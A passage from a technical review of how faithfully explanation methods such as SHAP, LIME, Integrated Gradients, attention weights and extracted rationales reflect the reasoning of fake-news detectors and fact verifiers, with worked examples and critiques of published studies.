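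The two-cue detector gives the Port Ellery headline a 0.95 probability of "fake" with both cues, 0.90 with either one and 0.20 with neither. The cues have equal Shapley values, so suppose the tie is broken in favour of "Shocking". Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.90, so its comprehensiveness is 0.05. Keeping it and removing everything else also gives 0.90, so its sufficiency is 0.05 too. "Shocking" is sufficient for the verdict but not necessary, so it scores well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness, even though the detector uses it.

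If the tester highlights both cues, comprehensiveness rises to 0.75 and sufficiency improves to zero. The AOPC is (0.05 + 0.75)/2 = 0.40, and the second deletion flips the label. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that k was too small to include all the interchangeable cues.

Researchers also use different versions of the formulas. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) counts any rise in confidence as zero and divides by the fall from blanking the whole text. In that version, the comprehensiveness of "Shocking" is 0.05/0.75, or about 7% of the possible fall.

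### SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on the ISOT corpus

Siwek and colleagues calculated all four scores for two neural networks, both trained on the ISOT corpus. The corpus contains 23,481 fake articles from websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable, and 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, so a detector can easily tell the two groups apart by learning to recognize Reuters articles. One network was an LSTM, which reads the words in order and updates a running memory. The other was a CNN, which scans the text through a five-word window and averages what it finds. Neither is a transformer. The researchers deleted words by replacing them with the padding token.

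| Network | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Deletions to flip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.7 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.3 |
| LSTM | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.4 |
| CNN | Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.2 |
| CNN | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.7 |
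| CNN | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.3 |

SHAP did best on the LSTM by every score, and Integrated Gradients did best on the CNN. Siwek and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every architecture. They describe the differences within each network as moderate, so a developer could reasonably choose by how much computing a method needs or how easy its explanations are to present. They warn against comparing the LSTM's scores with the CNN's, because the scores depend on the classifier as well as the explanation.

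The paper doesn't give k or the number of articles, but all six flip counts are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests a sample of 60 articles or a small multiple of 60. With so few articles, small differences, such as the gap of 0.2 deletions between LIME and Integrated Gradients on the LSTM, could be chance. The paper also had no control that deleted random words, so we can't tell from the table how much of each fall would have happened whichever words were deleted.

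### An average that doesn't match its last term

The LSTM's scores are hard to reconcile with each other. For Integrated Gradients, the probability fell by 0.441 on average over the curve, but the comprehensiveness was only 0.014. According to Siwek and colleagues, the curve usually covers the same k words as the other scores, in which case its last term is the comprehensiveness. With ten deletions, for example, the first nine falls would have to average 0.49, and the tenth deletion would have to bring the probability almost back to its original value. A single article might behave like that, but the average of a whole sample is unlikely to. The CNN's scores show the same pattern more weakly.

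One possible cause is that Siwek and colleagues define f as the probability of "real" for every article, whichever label the detector chose. Deleting the words that support the verdict lowers f for an article judged real but raises it for one judged fake. Suppose that deletions take f from 0.95 to 0.45 for an article judged real and from 0.05 to 0.55 for one judged fake. Both verdicts flip, but the "falls" are +0.50 and −0.50, which average to zero. If f were the probability of the original label, both falls would be 0.50.

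This could explain a comprehensiveness near zero but not the AOPC, because its formula uses the same probability and its terms should cancel in the same way. The two figures are consistent only if the program calculated them differently, perhaps by using the original label for the AOPC, or if k and m differed. The sufficiency scores of about 0.50 would also make sense if the LSTM classified nearly every heavily padded article as fake. The probability for real articles would then fall from almost 1 to almost 0, while the probability for fake ones would stay near 0.

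If the effects did cancel, the comprehensiveness column mostly measures how unevenly the deletions affected real and fake articles. SHAP's score on the LSTM is nearly thirteen times LIME's, but that would then be weak evidence about which explanation is more faithful. SHAP leads LIME by 7% on the AOPC and 2% on the flip count.

Another problem is that Siwek and colleagues ranked the words by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so the top words for an article that the detector calls fake can include strong evidence that the article is real. Deleting those words makes the detector more confident in its verdict, so a faithful explanation gets a worse result on the test.

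### Deletion tests on transformers

Guettl's master's thesis, *SHAP in Fake News Detection* (2023), tested SHAP on two fine-tuned BERT detectors, using 1,000 items for each, and included the random control. One detector labelled the titles of news stories from a competition on the data-science site Kaggle and was 98.4% accurate. The other labelled political statements from LIAR, a dataset built from PolitiFact's ratings, and was 56.1% accurate, only slightly better than guessing.

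In each title, Guettl replaced the tokens that had the largest SHAP scores with padding, then did the same with randomly chosen tokens. The last column below shows the drop in accuracy from the random replacements divided by the drop from the SHAP-based ones.

| Tokens deleted per title | Accuracy, SHAP's choice | Accuracy, random choice | Random fall as a share of SHAP's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% | 98.4% | |
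| 2 | 83.9% | 91.5% | 48% |
| 5 | 63.5% | 73.0% | 73% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 53.2% | 96% |

SHAP found tokens that mattered more than random ones, and its advantage was clearest in the first few deletions. But the titles averaged fewer than 19 tokens, and by the tenth deletion the choice of tokens made little difference. Reporting only the fall in accuracy from 98.4% to 51.2%, without the comparison to random deletion, would make SHAP look far more effective than it was.

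The reverse test gave weaker results. When Guettl kept only the ten tokens of each title that SHAP scored highest, accuracy was 59.9%, against 57.5% for ten random tokens. Those ten tokens, about half of a title, were far from enough for the detector to reproduce its usual classifications. SHAP's advantage over random selection was much larger on film reviews, which Guettl included for comparison. Keeping the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of an average of 289, gave 83.5% accuracy, against 67.5% for random tokens. A few strongly worded phrases may be enough to show whether a review is positive, whereas a detector of fake headlines seems to need more of the text.

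Another version of the test averaged each token's SHAP scores over the whole dataset and removed the highest-scoring fifth of the vocabulary from every item. On the titles, the probability fell by 0.41 on average, against 0.17 for a random fifth. On LIAR, removing a random fifth lowered it more (0.24 against 0.16). Guettl attributes this to the LIAR detector's low accuracy, but chance may also have played a part, since each comparison used a single random draw. On the titles, random deletion also lowered the probability more than SHAP-based deletion when 30% or 35% of the vocabulary was removed.

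The thesis set out to assess three properties: *correctness*, or faithfulness to the model; *output completeness*, or how much of the output the explanation accounts for; and *continuity*, or stability under small changes to the input. As a further check on correctness, Guettl computed SHAP scores for a copy of BERT with random weights. Their correlations with the trained detectors' scores were between −0.12 and 0.01 on the two news datasets, so the highlights depend on what the detector has learned. This is a minimum requirement that even a fairly poor method could meet.

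To test continuity, Guettl replaced about a tenth of the words with likely substitutes and divided the change in the SHAP scores by the change in the embeddings. The largest ratio was 4.8 for LIAR and 0.7 for the titles. Guettl concludes that SHAP has all three properties on these datasets. But stable scores are a good sign only where the detector itself is stable, because a faithful method's scores should change if a substitution changes how the detector reaches its verdict.

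In *Comparing Explainable AI Techniques In Language Models*, Vicentini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test on BERTimbau, a version of BERT for Brazilian Portuguese. They trained two detectors on each of two collections of Brazilian news, one on the original text and one on the text without *stop words*, very common words such as "the" and "of". For each of the four detectors, they then took 37 to 40 articles and deleted up to five of the top-ranked words from each, first using LIME's ranking and then using Integrated Gradients'.

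Deleting the highlighted words usually barely changed the detectors' confidence. With LIME's ranking, one detector's confidence fell from 0.968 to 0.960 after all five deletions. With Integrated Gradients, three of the four detectors mostly stayed above 0.92, and the fourth fell from 0.93 to about 0.90. Vicentini and colleagues infer that the detectors judge the text as a whole instead of relying on a few keywords. The results fit this reading, but they would look the same if the detectors had many redundant cues or if the explanations had picked the wrong words. The articles averaged roughly 100 words, so deleting even five correctly chosen words might not change a detector's confidence much.

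The exception was LIME on a detector trained with stop words. The detector's confidence fell from 0.972 after three deletions to 0.497 after four. Vicentini and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations are more accurate, but the result is strange. If the figures are averages over that detector's 37 articles, at least 18 of the articles must have lost confidence at the fourth deletion, since no article can lose more than 1. Before crediting LIME, one would want to know which words were deleted at that step and how four random deletions affected the same articles.

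### When the methods disagree

In the same Brazilian study, two explanation methods disagreed about the word "Lupa", the name of a fact-checking agency, in a real article that the detector had labelled correctly. Integrated Gradients scored the word as evidence that the article was fake, and LIME scored it as evidence that the article was real. Deleting "Lupa" and rerunning the detector would show which way the word pushed the verdict on that article.

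Simons (2023), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, measured disagreement between attribution methods more systematically. The thesis used ExPred, a verifier trained on FEVER claims, with one BERT-based stage that selects words from the evidence and another that labels the claim using only those words. Simons ranked the evidence words for 100 test claims by LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and compared the rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.05 for LIME and SHAP, 0.04 for LIME and Integrated Gradients, and 0.02 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. None of these values differed significantly from zero, and those for 100 training claims were even lower.

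The methods' rankings appeared unrelated to one another, partly because of the study's design. LIME and SHAP each had only 300 altered texts per claim, for inputs of up to 512 tokens, and a regression with fewer examples than words can't estimate every word's score reliably. Simons suspects that 300 was too few, but each claim already took about half an hour. Running LIME twice on the same claims would have shown how much of the disagreement was sampling noise. The methods also explained different things. LIME and SHAP altered the evidence before it entered the first stage, while Integrated Gradients explained only the second stage, using the words the first had already selected.

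A Shapley value and a local slope describe different aspects of the same detector, so even precise scores can differ without either being wrong. When they differ, a developer can't use the methods interchangeably. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the scores are correct, since two methods that fill in missing words in the same unrealistic way could share the same errors.

Comparing SHAP with a model whose workings are visible avoids some of these difficulties. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (2022), trained a logistic regression on 13,000 news articles. This kind of model gives each word or short phrase a fixed weight, which anyone can read, and adds up the results. They ranked the phrases by their average absolute SHAP score over the dataset and compared this with the ranking by weight. The overlap was greatest among the top 17 phrases,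 where the two lists shared ten, or 59%. For longer lists it settled between 35% and 40%.

Judging by its weights, the model relied heavily on the names of news outlets. "AP" had the 7th largest weight, "Natural News" the 9th and "Breitbart" the 30th, but none of them made SHAP's top 50. The only outlet name that did was "TASS", which ranked 3rd by weight and 30th by SHAP. Of the 32 entries that appeared only in SHAP's top 50, 20 consisted of function words such as "in" and "it", including "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may not be suitable for text.

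The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the two rankings measure different things. If SHAP treats phrases as independent and explains the sum before the model converts it to a probability, the exact score of phrase i in a linear model is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ measures how prominent the phrase is in the article, and x̄ᵢ is its average prominence. Suppose an outlet's name has a weight of 4 and appears in 1% of articles, with a prominence of 0.3. In those articles its score is about 1.19. In the others it is only −0.012, so the average absolute score is 0.024. Suppose "the" has a weight of 0.5 and its prominence typically differs from the average by 0.1. Its average absolute score is 0.05, twice that of the outlet's name, although its weight is an eighth as large. Both rankings are correct. The first shows what would matter most if it appeared, and the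 second shows what shifts the outputs most over the whole dataset.

Bašić and colleagues found the same word listed as the top reason for "reliable" in some articles and for "unreliable" in others, although its weight never changes. They call this impossible, but the formula also accounts for it, because the sign of φᵢ reverses when a word is less prominent in an article than it is on average.

Averaged scores can hide a rare cue that decides every article it appears in, so a developer who wants to find shortcuts should not rely on them. A fairer test of SHAP's faithfulness would compare its scores with the formula's, one article at a time. Bašić and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, but a transformer has no such list of weights, so they could only inspect several dozen of its explanations by eye. In one, "skating" counted towards "unreliable" in the title and towards "reliable" in the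 first sentence. They consider such a reversal unlikely to be real. It could be, because a transformer's representation of a word depends on where the word occurs, but nobody can tell from the highlights alone.

### Text with holes in it

The main objection to deletion tests is that they feed the detector text unlike anything in its training data. When confidence falls, the missing words may have been the reasons for the verdict, or the detector may be reacting badly to damaged text. Zhao and Aletras argue that a model is unlikely to process the corrupted text in the same way as the original. Siwek and colleagues acknowledge the problem, especially for an LSTM, whose memory must pass through all the padding. They advise readers to treat the paper's scores as relative.

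In Guettl's data, accuracy was 50.5% on the titles and 51.5% on LIAR when every token was replaced by padding. These figures exactly match the shares of unreliable titles and false statements in the two samples, as they would if both detectors called every blank text fake. In that case, deletions would push items towards "fake" whatever the explanation. The detector's confidence would fall little for a title it already calls fake, so even a perfect explanation would score poorly on comprehensiveness. For a title it calls real, confidence would fall after almost any large deletion. Dividing by the fall for a blank text, as Zhao and Aletras do, wouldn't help with the titles called fake, because the divisor would be close to zero.

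Detectors can also be sensitive to missing words that carry little meaning. When Vicentini and colleagues changed only whether the test articles contained stop words, the accuracy of three of their four detectors dropped to about 50%. Yet removing five top-ranked words barely affected two of those three, and strongly affected the third only when LIME ranked the words. These results suggest that the damage grows with the share of text removed. That would make sufficiency the more suspect score, because testing it usually means deleting nearly all the text.

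The simplest remedy is a random control, like the one in Guettl's thesis, which removes the same number of words at random. If the detector's score falls further when the highlighted words are removed, the extra fall must come from which words are missing. The control isn't perfect, since removing a verb may damage a sentence more than removing "the", whether or not the detector uses the verb's meaning.

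*Retraining after removal* deals with the objection more directly. The tester deletes the top-ranked words from every training and test article, trains a new detector on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Texts with gaps are no longer unusual for the new detector because it was trained on them. This takes a full training run for each method and each number of deletions, and Guettl lacked the computing power for it. More seriously, the result describes the new detector rather than the original. If "Shocking" and "insiders say" usually occur together, a detector retrained without "Shocking" can rely on the other cue and lose almost no accuracy, even if the original had relied entirely on "Shocking". The new detector can also learn to recognise fakes by where the gaps are, for example if the explanation method tends to highlight more words near the start of fake articles.

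Zhao and Aletras propose *soft masking*, which removes part of each word's embedding based on the word's score. To measure comprehensiveness, they set each number in a token's embedding to zero with a probability equal to the token's score, so a token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80% of its embedding and one with 0.1 loses about 10%. To measure sufficiency, they keep each number with that probability. Soft masking uses all the scores and doesn't require choosing k.

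To check whether this was an improvement, they paired real attributions with random scores and counted how often each measure rated the real ones higher. They used five attribution methods and four tasks (sentiment, news topics, medical evidence and reading comprehension), none of which was fake-news detection. The real attribution was rated higher in 39% of pairs with ordinary comprehensiveness and in 53% with the soft version. For sufficiency, the figures were 35% and 46%.

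Soft masking did better, but the figures are discouraging for both kinds of test. A measure that barely separates real attributions from random numbers is little help in ranking SHAP against LIME. Ties may explain part of the low rates, because the formulas turn every rise in confidence into a zero and a tie doesn't count as a preference. The real attributions may also have been little better than random, which can't be ruled out because nobody knows the model's true reasons. Soft masking also doesn't fully answer the objection, because transformers usually train with a small share of their internal numbers set to zero at random, but not with 80% of a word's embedding missing.

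The remaining option is to train the model on incomplete text from the start, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each block of training text, the program draws a masking rate between 0 and 1, replaces that share of the tokens with a mask token, and trains the model to restore them. The model therefore learns from texts missing anywhere from one word to nearly all of them, and the mask token comes to represent the absence of information. This training prepares the model for texts with masked words, as the *validity* condition requires.

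Their other condition, *agreement*, is stricter than any of the four deletion scores. For each intervention, it requires

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ,

where Δ is the observed change in the model's output before conversion to a probability, Δ̂ is the change that the attribution scores predict, and ξ is the permitted error. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the scores only to decide which words to delete and in what order. A method whose scores were all ten times too large would do just as well on them, but it would fail on agreement.

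Training a model on masked text doesn't by itself make its word scores agree with the effect of masking those words. Steerling-8B, which isn't a fake-news detector, highlights words using Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask to the actual word as consisting of states the model has trained on, but the path passes through blends of the two, and in training each position holds either the mask or a word. Their four measures of interpretability concern the topics through which the model routes its predictions, and none tests how well the word scores predict the effect of masking a word.

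A developer could use the same idea when fine-tuning a detector, by hiding a random share of the words in each training article and keeping the label. Madsen and colleagues expect this to give weaker guarantees than masking that begins in pretraining. For an article with every word hidden, such a detector could do no better than output the share of fakes in its training data. Learning to do this would remove the bias towards "fake" that apparently distorted the tests on BERT. The redundancy problem would remain, since masking one of two interchangeable cues would still barely lower the output.

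## Attention weights and extracted rationales as explanations

Developers can apply LIME and SHAP to detectors that were not designed to be explainable. Other detectors have built-in explanations, which show the reader either the attention weights the network gave to each sentence or the few sentences it passed to its final stage. Both kinds of explanation come from a part of the detector that helps produce the verdict, so they seem more likely to be faithful than scores computed afterwards. Whether they are faithful depends on what the rest of the network does with the text.

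### What attention weights are

A neural network that reads an article produces a list of numbers for each word, called a *hidden state*. To reach a verdict it has to combine them. An *attention* layer does this with a weighted average,

h = Σ αₜhₜ,

where hₜ is the hidden state of word t and the weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes the weights from the hidden states, and the final layer computes the verdict from h. If "Shocking" has a weight of 0.60 in the Port Ellery headline, its hidden state makes up 60% of the average. It seems natural to shade the words by their weights and call the result an explanation.

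Each layer of a transformer has several attention *heads* that work in parallel, and each head gives every token its own weighted average of the tokens' representations. BERT has 144 heads in total. If each of the headline's eleven words were one token, BERT would compute 144 × 11 × 11 = 17,424 attention weights for it. To get a single score per word, a researcher has to choose one head or a rule for averaging across heads, and different choices can highlight different words.

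### dEFEND

Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, used attention to explain a detector that reads a news article and the social media comments on it. They reasoned that a comment can point out what is wrong with a story. For example, a comment on the Port Ellery story saying that the water authority tests the supply every month would bear directly on the sentence about memory loss.

The detector reads the words with a GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, and produces a vector for each sentence and each comment. It places the sentence vectors side by side in a matrix S and the comment vectors in a matrix C, and computes

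F = tanh(CᵀWS),

where W holds weights learned in training. Each entry of F measures how closely one comment relates to one sentence. The detector uses F to score every sentence in the light of the comments and every comment in the light of the sentences. It then turns the scores into two sets of attention weights, one adding up to 1 over the sentences and the other over the comments. The two weighted averages go to the final layer, which outputs the probability of "fake". The explanation consists of the sentences and comments with the largest weights.

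dEFEND correctly labelled 90.4% of PolitiFact stories and 80.8% of GossipCop stories, more than the seven detectors that Shu and colleagues compared it with. Its accuracy fell when they replaced the joint attention with separate attention to sentences and to comments. So the joint attention helped the detector, though this doesn't show that the items with the largest weights drove any particular verdict.

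Shu and colleagues compared dEFEND's ranking of sentences with that of ClaimBuster, a program trained on election debates to recognise factual claims worth checking. To test its ranking of comments, they showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers the top five comments from dEFEND and from an earlier detector for each of 50 fake stories. The workers preferred dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 judgements. In a second task, workers rated each comment from 0 to 4 for how well it explained why the story was false, and dEFEND's rankings again did better.

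These are tests of plausibility. ClaimBuster ranks an article's sentences the same way whichever detector is being explained, and the workers knew nothing about how dEFEND operates. Nobody removed the top comments to see whether dEFEND's verdict changed.

One of the paper's own examples gives a reason to doubt that it would have. A false story claimed that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. dEFEND's top comment, which objected that a president has no power to grant citizenship, had a weight of only 0.0160. A meaningless fragment, "Walkaway from their", had a weight of 0.0080, just below the 0.0086 of a comment that Shu and colleagues count as explanatory. The four comments shown had a combined weight of 0.0377. Since the weights of all comments add up to 1, more than 96% of the weight in the average went to comments that the example left out.

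Later detectors used the same design. *EMIF* (2024), which also combines news sentences with user comments, describes its attention weights as a source of interpretability, although researchers had by then been debating for five years whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied LSTMs with a single attention layer, which closely resemble dEFEND. The tasks included film reviews, medical records and news topics, but not fake news.

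Their first experiment compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is deleted. On AG News, where the model separates world news from business news, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and gradients was 0.42 for world articles and 0.35 for business articles. For messages about hockey and baseball, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.13. When they replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, the AG News correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.75.

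In their next experiments, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. For many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. They also searched for *adversarial* weights, which differed as much as possible from the originals but produced almost the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial ones emphasised "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words couldn't both be mainly responsible for the prediction. The clearest exception was the task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, where a few words are enough to settle a positive diagnosis and moving attention away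 from them changed the output.

A simplified detector shows how the weights can matter so little. Suppose the final layer computes σ(Σ αₜuₜ), where uₜ is the score that it would give to hidden state t alone. Three of the headline's words have these scores:

| Word | Score uₜ | Original weight | Altered weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 2.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| water | 2.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| insiders | 2.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

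The original weights give a total of 2.785 and the altered ones 2.715, and σ turns both into a probability of 0.94. The scores are similar because an LSTM passes information along the sentence, so the hidden state for "water" also reflects the words around it. If "Shocking" alone mattered, its influence could have spread to all three states. Deleting it would then change the verdict even though moving attention away from it would not.

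Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiments on altered weights. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them and set them directly, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

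They proposed four tests. The first fixed all the attention weights at the same value and retrained the model. If a model does just as well with uniform weights, it doesn't need attention, and its attention weights are a poor explanation of its predictions. The second trained the same model from several random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. They varied little on short film reviews, but on the hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked unusual.

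The third test gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The fourth test trained an entire new model, the *adversary*, to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds (1 is perfect).

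| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia records | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
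| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | | | |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 | | | |

Uniform attention weights did almost as well as learned ones on AG News and the hockey and baseball messages, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets from their later tests. A developer can run the same check on a fake-news detector by training it once more with uniform weights.

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four remaining datasets, and the adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the learned weights aren't arbitrary. But a word that helps the simple network may not be one the LSTM relied on, so the result is better evidence that the weights pick out words useful for the task than that they show what the LSTM used.

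The fourth test partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's finding. On the IMDb reviews, an adversary reached an F1 of 0.906 and differed from the original model's predictions by 0.014 on average, although its attention weights were very different (a divergence of 0.405, where the maximum is 0.69). Consistent adversaries were harder to find than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention may serve as a plausible explanation, and that their result "should provide pause" to anyone looking for a single faithful one. The adversary shows that good predictions and sensible-looking weights aren't enough to establish faithfulness, but it doesn't prove that the original model's weights were unfaithful, because two models can reach the same predictions by different routes.

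### Where the question stands now

Researchers have since moved from LSTMs to transformers, and from comparing attention weights to disabling parts of the network. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews this work. In 2019, Michel and colleagues switched off BERT's attention heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. The heads with the largest average weights weren't necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that researchers then have to test these by intervening on the model. Redundant heads complicate such tests, just as redundant cues complicate tests that delete words.

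Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that each transformer layer mixes information across tokens, so it is unclear whether a vector in a late layer still corresponds to one word. A head that attends to the position of "water" in the last layer may be using information that came from "Shocking".

The most relevant recent experiment for verifiers is in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025). It uses factual questions rather than news, but it has a known right answer to check explanations against, which such experiments usually lack. Sun and colleagues gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage moved the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, to Ankara. A model that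 answered "Ankara" must have used the passage, and one that answered "Newport" must have used its memory. Faithful highlights should show which of the two the model used.

Attention weights from a single head in the last layer did badly, as did Integrated Gradients. With one contradictory passage, the highlights from either method removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about whether the model had used it. Blanking one token at a time and recording the effect typically removed about 20%, though results varied widely. The most reliable method overall, MechLight, also displays attention weights, but it first searches all layers for the head that contributes most to the chosen answer over its rival. So attention weights can carry some information, though perhaps very little when the head is chosen in the conventional way.

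When the models in this experiment had two long passages, both attention-based methods tended to favour the first, while token blanking and Integrated Gradients favoured the second, whichever passage the model had used. The evidence that a verifier displays as "most important" could therefore reflect the order of the passages rather than what the model used. Sun and colleagues also note that plain attention and Integrated Gradients had scored well on the usual deletion-based measures of faithfulness, which is another reason not to rely on those measures alone.

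According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), researchers still dispute whether attention weights are faithful explanations. The paper proposes a stricter test, which shifts a known share of the attention and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. None of the fake-news detectors discussed here has been tested this way, so developers who display a detector's attention weights have no evidence yet that the weights are faithful.

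### Select-then-predict models

An attention layer gives every word some weight, so even words left unshaded can affect the verdict. A *select-then-predict* model prevents this. Its *selector* reads the whole text and chooses a small part, called the extracted rationale, and its *predictor* produces the verdict from that part alone.

In the version described in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), the selector outputs a mask z with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. Training looks for a selector and predictor that give accurate verdicts while keeping a penalty small:

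Ω(z) = λ₁ max(0, |z|/L − d) + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁| / (L − 1).

Here |z| is the number of words kept, L is the length of the text, d is the share of words that the selector may keep without penalty, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each part. The second part counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it favours unbroken phrases. For the eleven-word headline with d = 0.2, keeping "insiders say" uses 18% of the words, which adds no penalty, and the mask switches once, which adds about 0.1λ₂. Adding "Shocking" raises the share to 27% and the switches to two, for a total penalty of about 0.07λ₁ + 0.2λ₂. The selector will add the word only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the increase in penalty.

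Training is difficult because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice with no gradient. The usual solution is to sample many masks and reinforce those that led to good predictions, but the results are noisy. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) avoids sampling by having the model solve the task from each sentence separately and learn to give the highest scores to the sentences that work best. On three datasets, the results were competitive with an ordinary BERT model that reads the whole input.

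Some fake-news detectors use the same idea. *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presents one with two selectors in sequence. The first picks the most useful reports about a claim from various media outlets, and the second picks sentences from those reports as the explanation. ExPred, the verifier in Simons's comparison of attribution methods, is also a select-then-predict model.

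### What the design guarantees

The predictor's output is

ŷ = P(x ⊙ z),

where x ⊙ z is the text with every unselected word blanked out. If a tester keeps the mask fixed and rewrites all the unselected words, the predictor receives exactly the same input and must give the same verdict. No experiment is needed to establish this. The objection that deletion tests feed a model damaged text doesn't arise either, because the predictor has seen only partial texts since the start of its training.

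But the mask isn't fixed when the detector runs. The selector computes it from the whole text, so the full formula is

ŷ = P(x ⊙ S(x)),

and any word can affect the verdict by changing what the selector keeps. Suppose the selector has learned the agency-name shortcut. When a headline lacks an agency name, it passes on the most sensational word. When the name is there, it passes on something neutral:

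| Headline | Selected words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without an agency name | "Shocking" | Fake |
| Same headline with an agency name in front | "tap water" | Real |

The predictor in this example does rely on the selected words, as designed, and has learned to associate "Shocking" with fake stories. But that word appears in both headlines. The verdict changed because the selector responded to the agency name, which it did not pass to the predictor. A moderator who saw only the rationales would attribute the change to the wrong word.

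*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes this weakness in general terms. An unrestricted selector can make its own prediction and encode it in the words it selects. A verdict of fake or real takes only one bit to encode, and a choice among eleven words can convey more than three. The selected words needn't be sensible. For example, a selector could keep "in" for every fake headline and "say" for every real one, and a predictor trained alongside it would learn the code. The training objective rewards accuracy and short selections, and this code achieves both.

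Jacovi and Goldberg call such rationales "Trojan explanations", according to *This Reads Like That* (2023). The kind in the table is harder to notice than a code because the selected text does support the label. It therefore looks like a good reason, even though the selector had already predicted the label from other information.

One of several proposed remedies is a *complement predictor*, which *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes as a model that tries to predict the label from the words left out of the rationale. The selector is trained to make this prediction fail. If the selector kept only "in", the complement predictor could still recognise a fake story from "Shocking" and "insiders say", so the selector has to include those words too. But this method can't expose a shortcut that depends on something missing. If fake stories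 can be recognised by the absence of an agency name, the complement predictor can still recognise them whichever words the selector picks, because the name is missing from the leftover words too.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first classifies the full text and then builds up a rationale until the rationale alone yields the same verdict. This prevents the selector from passing a decision to the predictor. However, the procedure only checks that the rationale is sufficient. The two-cue detector from earlier would pass with "Shocking" alone, even though "insiders say" would have yielded the same verdict.

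Some fact-checking research offers weaker evidence that its rationales are faithful. *Exploring Faithful Rationale for Multi-hop Fact Verification via Salience-Aware Graph Learning* (2022) calls its rationales faithful but scores them by their overlap with the sentences that annotators marked. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues, who cite it, object that systems with a separately trained explainer can't guarantee that the verifier relies on the evidence the explainer picks.

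### Scores for whole pieces of evidence

In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison so far of built-in and post-hoc explanations for verifiers. They scored whole pieces of evidence, usually a sentence or the content of a table cell. This makes the explanations readable for fact-checkers, and perturbing the input removes complete sentences without leaving gaps inside them.

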